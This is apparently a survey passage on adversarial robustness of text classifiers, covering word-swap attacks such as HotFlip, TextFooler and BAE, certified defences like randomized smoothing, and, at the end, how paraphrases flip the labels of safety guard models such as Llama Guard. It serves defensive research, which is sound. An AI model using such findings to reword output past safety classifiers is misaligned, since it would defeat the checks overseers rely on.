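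Even the exact constant would help little with most texts, because one unusually sensitive text sets it for all of them. Text C raises $D$ for the linear model to 5.0. For text B, which needs five edits, the bound is then 2.2 / 5.0, which rounds up to one edit and so guarantees nothing. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect" and changed the BERT classifier's label, the logit moved by more than nine units. Any $D$ that holds for all of that classifier's texts is therefore above nine, and the bound can rule out a one-word flip only for texts with a confidence above 0.9999. Yet in the tests by Yang and colleagues, four in five short reviews withstood every one-word swap. They trained their own BERT and used a different list of synonyms, but the contrast shows how much a global constant can understate robustness.

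*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) also says such bounds are loose because a tight value for the constant is hard to find and because the constant describes only the worst case. A local constant, which covers only inputs near a given one, is never larger than the global constant and is often much smaller. But computing it exactly is NP-complete (*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, 2025), so researchers use estimates or upper limits that are still somewhat loose. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) argues that training can make a network about equally steep everywhere, which brings the two constants close together. Some researchers now train text classifiers to have a known constant.

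La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measured how far a word's vector can move before the label changes in networks of the generation before BERT. They expressed this distance as a fraction of the widest distance in the vector space. For AG News and one common set of word vectors, they could prove the label safe only up to an average of 0.005, while the closest swap they found that changed it was at an average of 0.898. Part of this gap is an artefact, because they entered the full width of the space whenever the search found no such swap. Another part arises because the proof has to cover every vector in the region, including those that belong to no word.

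Dividing every text's margin by the same global constant doesn't change how the texts rank, so ranking them by margin amounts to assuming that they are all equally sensitive to edits. A better ranking requires an estimate of each text's sensitivity.

### Estimating sensitivity from gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which a network's output changes as each number in its input changes. Someone with access to the network's internals can compute it for all inputs at once by running the network once forwards and once backwards. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to estimate the effect of every possible swap without trying any of them. Their method represents each position in the text as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column of the current character or word. Replacing $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1 from one column to another, so the estimated change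 is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where $J$ is the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. A review of 20 words with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 600,000 possible single swaps. Scoring each exactly would take 600,000 runs of the network, and HotFlip estimates them all from two.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one AG News item changed the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. To find several changes, the method recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the ten best sets of changes so far. When it could change up to a tenth of the characters, it made the classifier assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to more than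 90% of the items.

Word swaps were much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier on SST, allowing only close synonyms of the same part of speech and leaving function words alone. With one or two swaps, they flipped only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. They attribute this to the strict rules, but the gradient estimate is also poorly suited to word swaps. It assumes that the network's output changes linearly around the current input, which is exact for the linear model above and reasonable for tiny changes in a smooth network. Lei and colleagues object that the vectors of two synonyms may lie far apart, and that the slope of these networks changes abruptly at some points. A gradient also misses interactions between words. In the "funny and moving" review, it would give both words small values, because neither swap has much effect until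 the other is made. Dividing the margin by the largest estimated drop therefore gives a guess at the minimum number of edits, which may be too high or too low.

The gradient of the loss has a further flaw as a measure of sensitivity, because it shrinks as confidence grows. With two labels and a correct prediction, $J = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{dm} = -(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the confidence. A swap that lowers the margin by 5.0 in text C, at a confidence of 0.99, gets an estimated effect on the loss of 0.05. The swap worth 2.5 in text A, at a confidence of 0.90, gets 0.25. Text C then looks five times less sensitive than text A although it is twice as sensitive. Within one text the factor is the same for every swap, so an attacker can ignore it. Anyone comparing texts should take the gradient of the margin instead.

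### When confidence ranks texts correctly

Suppose that the ratio of margin to sensitivity is a fair guide to the minimum edit count, and write $D(x)$ for the sensitivity of the individual text $x$. If $x$ has a larger margin than $x'$, it also has the larger ratio whenever

$$\frac{D(x)}{D(x')} < \frac{m(x)}{m(x')}$$

So confidence ranks texts correctly as long as sensitivity rises by a smaller factor than the margin does, or does not rise at all. Text C has 2.1 times the margin of text B but ten times the sensitivity, so it needs fewer edits despite its higher confidence.

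Sensitivity might rise with the margin because a single heavily weighted word can produce a large margin, and replacing that word can remove much of it. When the margin comes from many words with modest weights, each swap removes only a small part. La Malfa and colleagues found that both kinds of network they tested withstood edits better on texts with several words pointing to the same label. They also found that classifiers trained on long reviews were more robust than those trained on short ones, which they attributed to long texts spreading the evidence over more words.

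With more than two labels, the label with the second-highest logit may not be the easiest one to reach. For example, a news item's logit for business might be 1.5 above its logit for science and 2.0 above its logit for world news. If the best swap narrows the gap to science by 0.5 and the gap to world news by 2.2, one edit changes the label to world news. The margin of 1.5 measures only the gap to science, so predicting the number of edits requires a separate sensitivity for each gap.

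Confidence is a less reliable guide for comparing two classifiers than for comparing two texts within one classifier, because the classifiers can differ in sensitivity. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten makes it more confident, but also makes its $D$ ten times larger. Differences in design also matter. On SST, La Malfa and colleagues varied the length of the word vectors, and the distance they could prove safe fell from 0.278 with 5 dimensions to 0.002 with 100.

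Within a single classifier, confidence sometimes predicts robustness. La Malfa and colleagues took three AG News items and counted the words for which a single replacement changed the label. They found such a replacement for 47 of 48 words in the item with a confidence of 0.53, 3 of 33 at 0.75, and none of 42 at 0.86. They chose the items as illustrations, and some of the replacements changed the meaning, such as "U.S." for "China".

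## Can a text classifier be built whose score guarantees robustness?

Ordinary training does not limit how much a single edit can change a classifier's score, so the score does not guarantee robustness. Researchers have used two methods to build classifiers whose scores do. One trains the network so that no single edit can lower the margin, the gap between the scores of the top two labels, by more than a known amount. The other replaces the score with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. Both methods give a certified radius, the number of edits within which the label provably cannot change. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

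### Limiting what one edit can do

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits the effect of edits with a method called LipsLev. Its classifiers read one character at a time, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The certified radius is the margin divided by the largest drop one edit can cause in it, rounded down.

Their network is simple enough that they can calculate this limit. It looks up a vector for each character, passes a filter over every window of 5 or 10 characters, adds up the results and computes the logits from the sum. Replacing a character changes its vector by no more than the largest distance between any two character vectors. If the filter is ten characters wide, each character appears in ten windows, once at each position of the filter, so the filter can magnify the change by at most the sum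 of its strengths at the ten positions. The last layer can magnify it by at most the difference between two labels' weights. Multiplying these three numbers gives the limit for the whole network, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend to insertions and deletions.

Training divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, so one edit can never lower the margin by more than 1. The certified radius is then the margin, rounded down. With two labels, a margin just above 2 means a confidence of 0.88, which in this classifier rules out a flip by any two character edits.

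The AG News results, on 1,000 test items, show how much of the real robustness this method can prove. Charmer is an attack that edits characters, and the exhaustive check runs the classifier on every possible version of the text.

| AG News, 74.80% correct before any edit | One character edit | Two character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Correct after every possible edit | 62.07% | Too slow to compute |
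| Correct after the Charmer attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |

At one edit, the certificate misses 23% of the items even though the classifier labels them correctly whatever the edit. At two edits, the true share of items that the classifier always labels correctly is between 13.93% and 46.47%. But LipsLev needs only one run of the network per text, which takes about 0.01 seconds. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds on average, because a news item can have more than 85,000 versions one edit away.

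The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem, since BERT labels about 94% of AG News items correctly. On SST, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the same small network with and without the limit. Without it, the network classified 87.2% of the texts correctly, but they could certify none, because by their formula a single edit might lower the margin by 129. With it, accuracy was 66.6% and certified accuracy 7.2%. They also tried penalising sensitivity during training instead of imposing the limit. With the strongest penalty, one version reached 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, but it had become robust by nearly ignoring its input, as a program that always returned the more common label would also score 55.7%.

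LipsLev is recent, but these tests use networks with a single convolutional layer, a design older than BERT. The method does not extend to BERT because BERT's attention mechanism has no finite limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. BERT also splits text into words and pieces of words before processing it, and nobody has yet worked out how much one edit can change that split.

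### Reducing sensitivity without certifying texts

A single limit for the whole network treats all directions of change alike. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a separate limit for each pair of an input number and an output number. They call the resulting table the Growth Bound Matrix. If $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ is the most that output $i$ can change per unit of change in input $j$, then changing the inputs by $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ changes output $i$ by at most

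$$\sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Training then minimises the sum of all the entries, as a penalty, along with the classification error. The penalty has little effect on accuracy on unedited text. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM classified 89.6% of unedited reviews correctly with the penalty and 89.1% without it. Under the PWWS attack, its accuracy was 76.8% with the penalty and 0.2% without it.

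Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but their results list the same number as accuracy under one attack, PSO. It is not a certified accuracy in the sense used here, and another attack, PWWS, lowered the same network's accuracy further. The matrix could in principle certify individual texts. For an LSTM, however, it covers the reading of only one word, so a proof for a whole review would have to combine the limits for hundreds of words. These experiments are evidence that reducing sensitivity makes attacks harder, but they do not establish how many edits a classifier with a given margin is guaranteed to withstand.

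### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing makes many random variations of a text, has an existing classifier (the base classifier) label each one, and returns the label with the most votes. The resulting smoothed classifier scores each label by its share of the votes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the variations by deleting each element of the input independently with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$. If the elements are words and $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.9, a variation of a 40-word news item keeps four words on average.

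The proof that the vote share limits the effect of edits is short when the adversary only replaces words. Let $\mu$ be the share of votes for the chosen label, and let the adversary replace $r$ words. Now delete the same positions from the original and from the altered text. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, all $r$ replaced words are among those deleted, so the two copies are identical and get the same vote. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, which have probability $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. At worst, each of those cases was a vote for the label and becomes a vote against it. The new share is therefore at least

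$$\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$$

Inserting a word lowers the guaranteed share less than replacing one. The inserted word is deleted from a copy with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, which leaves an ordinary copy of the original, so the share is at least $p_{\text{del}}\,\mu$. Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and replacements can lower the guaranteed share more than $r$ replacements can. The argument holds for any base classifier.

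With two labels, the smoothed classifier keeps its label as long as the share stays above 0.5. The table gives the lowest possible share after different numbers of edits when $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.9.

| Vote share before edits | After 2 edits | After 5 edits | After 6 edits | After 7 edits | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 5 |
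| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 6 |
| 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 6 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote certifies only six edits, because $0.9^7$ is below 0.5. Certifying more edits requires deleting more of the text. The largest possible radius is 13 edits at a deletion rate of 95% and 68 at 99%.

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on classifying programs as malicious or harmless, with single bytes as the elements. The median certified radius was 6 bytes at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, each the maximum for that rate. At least half of the files therefore got almost unanimous votes, and their radius depended on the deletion rate, not the score. At a rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 bytes and accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for a classifier without smoothing. At 99.9%, accuracy fell to 83.7%.

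The owner can also move the threshold. If a spam filter returns "spam" whenever at least 20% of the copies get that label, and $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.9, a unanimous vote for spam certifies 15 edits instead of 6, while a unanimous vote for "not spam" certifies only 2. This suits a filter because spammers, unlike ordinary senders, have a reason to disguise their messages. In the malware tests, moving the threshold raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without changing the overall accuracy.

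Computing the exact vote share would require classifying every possible copy, and the number of copies doubles with each additional word. In practice, the program classifies a few thousand random copies and uses a cautious estimate of the share, so a certificate holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

### The vote share is not the softmax confidence

Softmax confidence is computed on the whole text, while the vote share depends on how the base classifier labels fragments of it, so the two can differ widely. The three invented reviews from the linear model show how. Suppose each word is deleted with probability 0.5, and a copy in which the weights tie counts as a vote for negative.

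| | Softmax confidence | Share of votes for positive | Swaps needed to flip the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, "A superb thriller with a slow start" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Text B, "A warm, witty, tender, clever and lively film" | 0.90 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Text C, "A flawless film with a good cast" | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1 |

After random deletion, text A gets a positive vote only if "superb" remains, which happens half the time. Text B gets one if any of its five adjectives remains. Text B ranks first by vote share and by the number of swaps needed to flip it, but text C ranks first by softmax confidence. Text B's evidence is spread over several words, which protects it against both swaps and random deletion.

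The same example shows why smoothing reduces accuracy on short texts. At a deletion rate of 0.9, text B loses all five adjectives in 59% of its copies, so the smoothed classifier labels this glowing review negative. At a rate of 0.5, the label is right but the certified radius is zero for all three reviews, although text B withstands four swaps in the linear model.

### Certificates for news, reviews and spam

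Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied random deletion to text, with whole words as the elements, and extended the proof to more than two labels. If the leading label has vote share $\mu_1$ and the runner-up $\mu_2$, then $r$ edits can lower the first by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$ and raise the second by the same amount. The label is safe as long as

$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2\,(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})$$

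The gap between the top two vote shares serves the same purpose as the logit margin in LipsLev. At a deletion rate of 0.9, a top share of 0.70 certifies two edits if the runner-up has the other 0.30, and three if the runner-up has only 0.10.

They used RoBERTa, a network the size of BERT, as the base classifier and trained it on texts with words deleted. This training matters because a classifier that has seen only whole texts usually labels fragments badly. The table gives their results at a deletion rate of 90%. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used a collection of emails and two datasets of unreliable or satirical news.

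| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 91.72% | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.22% | 93.18% | 5 |

These certificates are much stronger than those from LipsLev. On AG News, at least half of the items had a radius of three words or more and about 8% had the wrong label, so the certified accuracy at three words is at least 41%. LipsLev's certified accuracy was 13.93% at two characters. A word edit can replace a whole word, so it covers any number of character edits inside that word. A radius-3 certificate for a typical news item covers more than $10^{18}$ altered texts, too many to check one at a time.

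Huang and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because sentiment often depends on a single adjective, whereas many parts of a text can reveal that it is spam or unreliable news. Length alone does not explain the differences, since IMDB reviews and the emails are about equally long. More deletion helps only up to a point. At 99% deletion, accuracy on AG News fell to 25.05%, no better than guessing among four labels, because about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word item have no words left.

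Certifying a text requires classifying about 5,000 copies of it, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the shares. Huang and colleagues report that certifying their datasets took about 250 hours in total on a high-end graphics processor. Since smoothing needs only the base classifier's labels, an owner could in principle apply it to a large language model behind a commercial service. This would take thousands of calls per text, and accuracy would probably suffer without training on fragments.

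### Certificates for synonym swaps

*SAFER*, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), covers an adversary who may change every word in the text, but only to one of its listed synonyms, whereas deletion certificates cover a few edits that can use any words. SAFER makes each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words.

If the adversary swaps a word for a synonym, the copies draw that word from the synonym's list instead. The two lists mostly overlap. If they share 98 of 100 words, the swap changes the vote in at most 2% of the copies. For several words the overlaps multiply, so if a text has 20 replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.98, its vote shares can move by at most $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 0.33. The text is certified if the gap between the top two shares is more than twice that. With two labels, the top share must be above 0.83. The certificate has no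 radius because it covers either all combinations of synonyms or none.

On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the reviews with BERT and 81.16% with an older convolutional network, whose accuracy before any attack was 88.09%. Longer lists made that network less accurate, but nearly every review it still labelled correctly could be certified. With 20 words per list, it labelled 88.47% of the reviews correctly and 65.58% were certified. With 1,000 words, the figures were 67.54% and 65.13%. On a set of Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the best earlier method.

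### Edits and texts that certificates do not cover

SAFER's 87.35% applies only to synonyms on its own list, which requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between word vectors, while TextFooler accepts 0.7. Bouri and Saoud report that SAFER's accuracy on IMDB is 9.5% under TextFooler's default settings. Some of the gap may come from the two teams setting up SAFER differently, but the certificate doesn't cover substitutes missing from SAFER's synonym list. It also doesn't cover inserting even a single word, as BAE and CLARE do.

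The deletion certificates cover any word, but only a limited number of edits. In the CERT-ED experiments, Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News items with TextFooler. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.1% with smoothing and from 94.5% to 22.1% without it. In Jin and colleagues' test, TextFooler changed 22% of words on average. That would be about eight words in a 38-word item, and no certificate at a deletion rate of 90% covers more than six.

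A certificate can also cover edits that ought to change the label. Huang and colleagues point out in *RS-Del* that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 on "He likes cat" must be wrong about one of the other two. This matters less for spam, since changing one word rarely turns spam into an ordinary email. For sentiment, a large radius that covers arbitrary word changes is not desirable, and a synonym certificate fits the task better.

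Finally, a certificate gives only a lower limit on the number of edits needed to flip a text. A text with a radius of 2 may withstand ten edits, while one with a radius of 5 may flip after six, so a higher score guarantees a higher minimum but does not prove that one text is harder to flip than another. A radius of zero means only that the proof failed. In the LipsLev tests on AG News, more than a third of the items that withstood every possible one-character edit had no certificate.

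## Does confidence identify the texts that are easiest to flip?

Certificates exist only for classifiers built to provide them. For an ordinary classifier, confidence is the easiest sign to obtain of which texts a very mild edit could flip. Some researchers have used a classifier's uncertainty to pick the examples most worth altering in adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. Raina and Gales (2023) tested confidence on text and found that it was poor at identifying the texts that are easiest to flip. A small network trained for the task did better, but only for the attack it had learned from.

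### How the test measured robustness

Raina and Gales trained four networks of about the same size, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, to classify the film reviews in SST and the tweets in Twitter Emotions. They then looked for the mildest edit with which TextFooler could flip each text, judging mildness by how little the meaning changed. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns a text into a vector of length one. If $h$ is the vector of the original and $\tilde{h}$ that of the edited text, the distance between them is

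$$1 - h \cdot \tilde{h}$$

The distance between the two texts' vectors is zero when the vectors are the same and grows as the texts differ more in meaning. For TextFooler, the measurement also includes the distance between the vectors of each replaced word and its substitute. A text's minimum perturbation size is the smallest limit on these distances under which the attack still succeeds.

Distance is used to measure effort because a text attack has to preserve meaning, and a word count would treat replacing "film" with "movie" the same as replacing it with "motorbike". But one swap usually moves the vector of a long text less than that of a short one, so a text may look easy to attack partly because it is long. The measured distances are also only upper limits on the smallest distance needed, since TextFooler often misses milder edits that would work.

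Raina and Gales plotted the share of texts that TextFooler flipped at each limit, then called a text attackable if its size was below 0.15 and robust if above 0.35. Texts in between belong to neither group.

### Confidence against a trained detector

The task was to find the texts on which ELECTRA was weak without attacking it. One predictor used ELECTRA's own confidence, flagging the texts it classified with the least confidence as attackable and those it classified with the most as robust. Another used the average confidence of the other three classifiers, for cases where nobody can query the target.

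Raina and Gales compared these with a detector made of three small networks. Each network takes the features that BERT, XLNet or RoBERTa computes from a text and returns a probability that the text is attackable. They attacked the validation texts with TextFooler before training the detector on them, and trained a separate version to find robust texts.

They scored the predictors by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really are attackable, with recall $R$, the share of attackable texts that get flagged:

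$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect predictor scores 1. The table gives the best F1 that any threshold produced.

| Texts to find | Dataset | ELECTRA's confidence | Average confidence of the other three | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | SST | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| Attackable | Twitter Emotions | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Robust | SST | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 |
| Robust | Twitter Emotions | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |

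The detector outscored confidence in every comparison, nearly doubling its score for attackable reviews but barely improving on it for robust ones. The lead was clearer for texts that were attackable on all four classifiers, which the detector was trained to find. For those texts, it scored 0.281 on SST, compared with 0.103 for ELECTRA's confidence, and 0.435 on Twitter, compared with 0.299.

Confidence did better than the detector at identifying texts that were attackable on some classifiers but not others. For reviews that were attackable on ELECTRA but not on all of the other three classifiers, ELECTRA's confidence scored 0.165 and the detector 0.130. For tweets that were attackable on ELECTRA alone, the scores were 0.062 and 0.055. Raina and Gales attribute this to the confidence predictor's direct access to ELECTRA. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average confidence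 of the other three classifiers did just as well, scoring 0.165 on the reviews and 0.063 on the tweets.

### Reading the F1 scores

F1 depends on how common the attackable texts are. If a share $\pi$ of the texts is attackable, a predictor that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

The lowest possible threshold flags everything, so the best F1 over all thresholds is at least the F1 of flagging everything. A best F1 of 0.244 on SST therefore implies that at most 14% of the reviews were attackable, and 0.457 on Twitter implies that at most 30% of the tweets were. If the real shares were close to these limits, confidence was little or no help. This seems likely for the tweets, because two different confidence scores both reached exactly 0.457, as they would if neither could beat flagging everything. Raina and Gales do not state this; it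 is an inference from the published scores.

On SST, confidence carried some information. On the reviews that only some classifiers were weak on, the detector scored 0.130 and confidence scored 0.165. Flagging everything cannot score higher than the detector, so confidence must have scored above it.

The same arithmetic applies to a second experiment, in which Raina and Gales used the same detector, still trained on TextFooler, to find texts that BAE could flip easily. BAE's perturbation sizes are much smaller, partly because they include only the distance between whole texts, so they lowered the size limit for attackable texts to 0.03. On SST, the two confidence scores and the detector all scored 0.555 at finding texts attackable on all four classifiers. Flagging every review would also score 0.555 if 38% of them were attackable. On Twitter, the three predictors scored 0.582 or 0.583, about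 what flagging every text would score if 41% were attackable. Most likely none of them could tell the attackable texts from the rest, though this too is an inference.

Confidence and robustness can be related even when the F1 is low. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts are attackable and that 30 of them are among the 200 texts classified with the least confidence. A text in that group is then six times as likely to be attackable as one outside it (15% against 2.5%), but flagging all 200 gives a precision of 0.15, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of only 0.24. So confidence could be useless for picking out individual weak texts even if robustness clearly rises with it over thousands of texts. Raina and Gales do not give the correlation between confidence and perturbation size, which would have shown how strong that trend is.

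### Attacks disagree about which texts are easy

The detector's failure on BAE may mean that the effort needed to flip a text depends on the attack. Raina and Gales ranked the validation texts by the perturbation size that TextFooler needed and again by the size that BAE needed. They compared the two rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.026 and 0.165 across three classifiers and two datasets, so texts that were easy to flip with one attack were hardly more likely than others to be easy to flip with the other.

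Part of this is noise from two imperfect searches, and part comes from the different ways of measuring size. But the attacks also draw on different words. TextFooler takes substitutes from a synonym table, BAE from BERT's suggestions, and PWWS from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. In the linear model of the earlier examples, "A superb thriller with a slow start" flips after one swap because "superlative" is on the list and has a low weight. If a different attack had only "wonderful" to offer, with a weight of 2.8, the margin would hardly move. The confidence is 0.90 in both cases because it is computed before anyone chooses an attack, so it can't reflect which words that attack may use.

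One score can still correlate with two attacks that disagree, up to a point. If the two sets of sizes have a rank correlation of $\rho$, a score that correlates equally with both can reach at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For the values Raina and Gales found, the limit is between 0.72 and 0.76. To reach it, a score would have to combine whatever makes a text vulnerable to TextFooler with whatever makes it vulnerable to BAE.

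They also ran TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and a genetic algorithm called IGA on the SST test set, using each attack's default settings. The table shows the share of correctly classified reviews that each attack flipped on BERT and ELECTRA.

| Attack | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7% | 76.1% |
| BAE | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| PWWS | 78.2% | 73.3% |
| IGA | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| At least one of the four | 96.1% | 97.3% |

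Surviving one attack therefore usually doesn't show that a text is robust. Some reviews do seem to be hard for every attack, since 3.9% survived all four attacks on BERT, compared with the 0.3% expected if the attacks succeeded independently of one another. The detector trained on TextFooler also had some success in finding the SST reviews that were robust against BAE, with an F1 of 0.250 compared with 0.129 for the average confidence of the three other classifiers.

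### The same test on images

Attacks on images agree with each other much more than attacks on text do. An earlier study, *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023), ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels. It ranked the images by the perturbation size each attack needed to flip them, measured as the largest change to any pixel. The ranking from a simple one-step attack had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with the rankings from five other attacks, even though some of the attacks search in very different ways. All of the image attacks can shift any pixel by any small amount, while each text attack has to choose from its own list of words.

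Confidence also did better on images. On CIFAR-10, the target network's own confidence scored an F1 of 0.693 for attackable images, against the detector's 0.683, and 0.501 for robust images, against 0.435. On CIFAR-100 the detector was ahead, slightly for attackable images (0.874 to 0.845) and by much more for robust ones (0.385 to 0.134). The high scores for attackable images partly reflect how common they are, since flagging every image would score 0.845 if 73% were attackable. Raina and Gales conclude from the image study that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. Their CIFAR-10 results don't support such a general conclusion, and other researchers have found a close link between margin and robustness in some image models.

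Raina and Gales also tested the detector on choosing images for adversarial training, the problem that had led others to use confidence. They chose images by the detector's score, by entropy (a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the labels) or at random. Choosing by the detector's score gave the most robust network at every number of images they tried.

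### Measures that do not depend on one attack

If attacks disagree, it would be better to measure a text's robustness in a way that doesn't depend on how any one attack searches. One such measure is what La Malfa and colleagues call the maximal safe radius, the largest distance that word vectors can move in any direction without changing the label.

However, the radius depends on the word vectors. La Malfa and colleagues point out that common vectors, which are learned from which words appear near each other, place "good" and "bad" close together because both fit sentences such as "the movie was good". Words a short distance apart can therefore have opposite meanings. The researchers consider the radius a better measure for vectors trained along with the classifier, which tend to group words by the label they support.

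*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) instead estimates the minimum number of word swaps needed to change the label. The program tests every allowed single swap, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until the label changes. The number of swaps it has reached is a lower limit on the minimum. It also runs an attack that gives an upper limit, then lowers that limit by restoring any original words whose replacement wasn't needed to change the label. Both limits are valid whenever the program stops. For one restaurant review, they were 1 and 9 after the single swaps, and both were 3 after the groups of three.

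BERT classified almost 900 of 1,000 short film reviews correctly. For more than 850 of these, the two limits met by the time the program had tested pairs of swaps, so one or two swaps were enough to flip them. Even an exact count of edits depends on the word list. Sun and Ruan allowed 50 synonyms per word. Yang and colleagues allowed five, and in their tests 60% of short reviews withstood every combination of two swaps.

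The program's upper limits also show how many more words common attacks change than they need to. The table gives the average number of words changed per flip against BERT, with TextVerifier stopped after single swaps. BERT-Attack and BAE both take their substitute words from BERT.

| Method | Short film reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.15 | 8.82 |
| PWWS | 2.51 | 6.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.23 | 6.48 |
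| TextVerifier | 1.57 | 3.67 |

Each average covers only the texts that the method flipped, so the rows do not describe exactly the same texts. Still, TextFooler changed about twice as many words as necessary. If the excess varies from text to text, it obscures any link between confidence and the number of changes needed. TextVerifier's minimum counts would make a cleaner test. Sun and Ruan did not compare them with confidence, although their program already reads the classifier's probabilities for every candidate text.

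### Which edits readers notice

An attacker may care more about whether readers notice something odd than about word counts or vectors. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, paid readers to rate film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly written by a person) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The readers saw only one version of each review, so they could not compare an edited review with its original.

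| Version | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack (synonyms) | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Attack using misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

BAE's edits aroused the most suspicion, although Raina and Gales measured much smaller perturbations for BAE than for TextFooler. The two results come from different texts and the sizes are not measured in quite the same way, but they suggest that a small distance between sentence vectors does not make an edit hard to notice. Tonni and colleagues also compared the ratings with eleven automatic measures of how similar each altered review was to its original, and found correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. The Universal Sentence Encoder was not among the measures, so this is only indirect evidence against it.

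Readers' ratings are an unreliable standard too. Of the 315 reviews that three readers rated, only 43 got the same score from all three. An earlier survey also found the opposite order, with readers more suspicious of TextFooler's texts than of BAE's. The ratings are still partly predictable, since scores from a model that Tonni and colleagues trained on them had a correlation of 0.515 with ratings of new reviews. When they made TextFooler avoid edits that this model scored as suspicious, readers preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs. An attacker could therefore also require that edits be unlikely to be noticed, which would again change which texts are easy to flip.

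### Newer classifiers and ordinary rewording

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test on large language models used as text classifiers, with an adversary choosing the edits. The evidence on attackable texts therefore comes from 2023 and from models of BERT's size. Recent studies have looked at ordinary rewording, which is a weaker test because nobody searches for the most damaging wording.

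Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models, which are language models that check whether another model's answers are safe. Each guard model gives an answer a score, which is the probability that the answer is safe. They had a small language model write answers to prompts about sensitive topics, paraphrase each answer and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. The table groups the answers by the guard model's score for the original and shows the share in each group for which at least one paraphrase changed the label.

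| Guard model | Score 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | Score between 0.25 and 0.75 | Score 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.25% | 83% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.80% | 77% | 75% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.06% | 24% | 60% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.77% | 49% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58% | 50% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49% | 51% | 53% |

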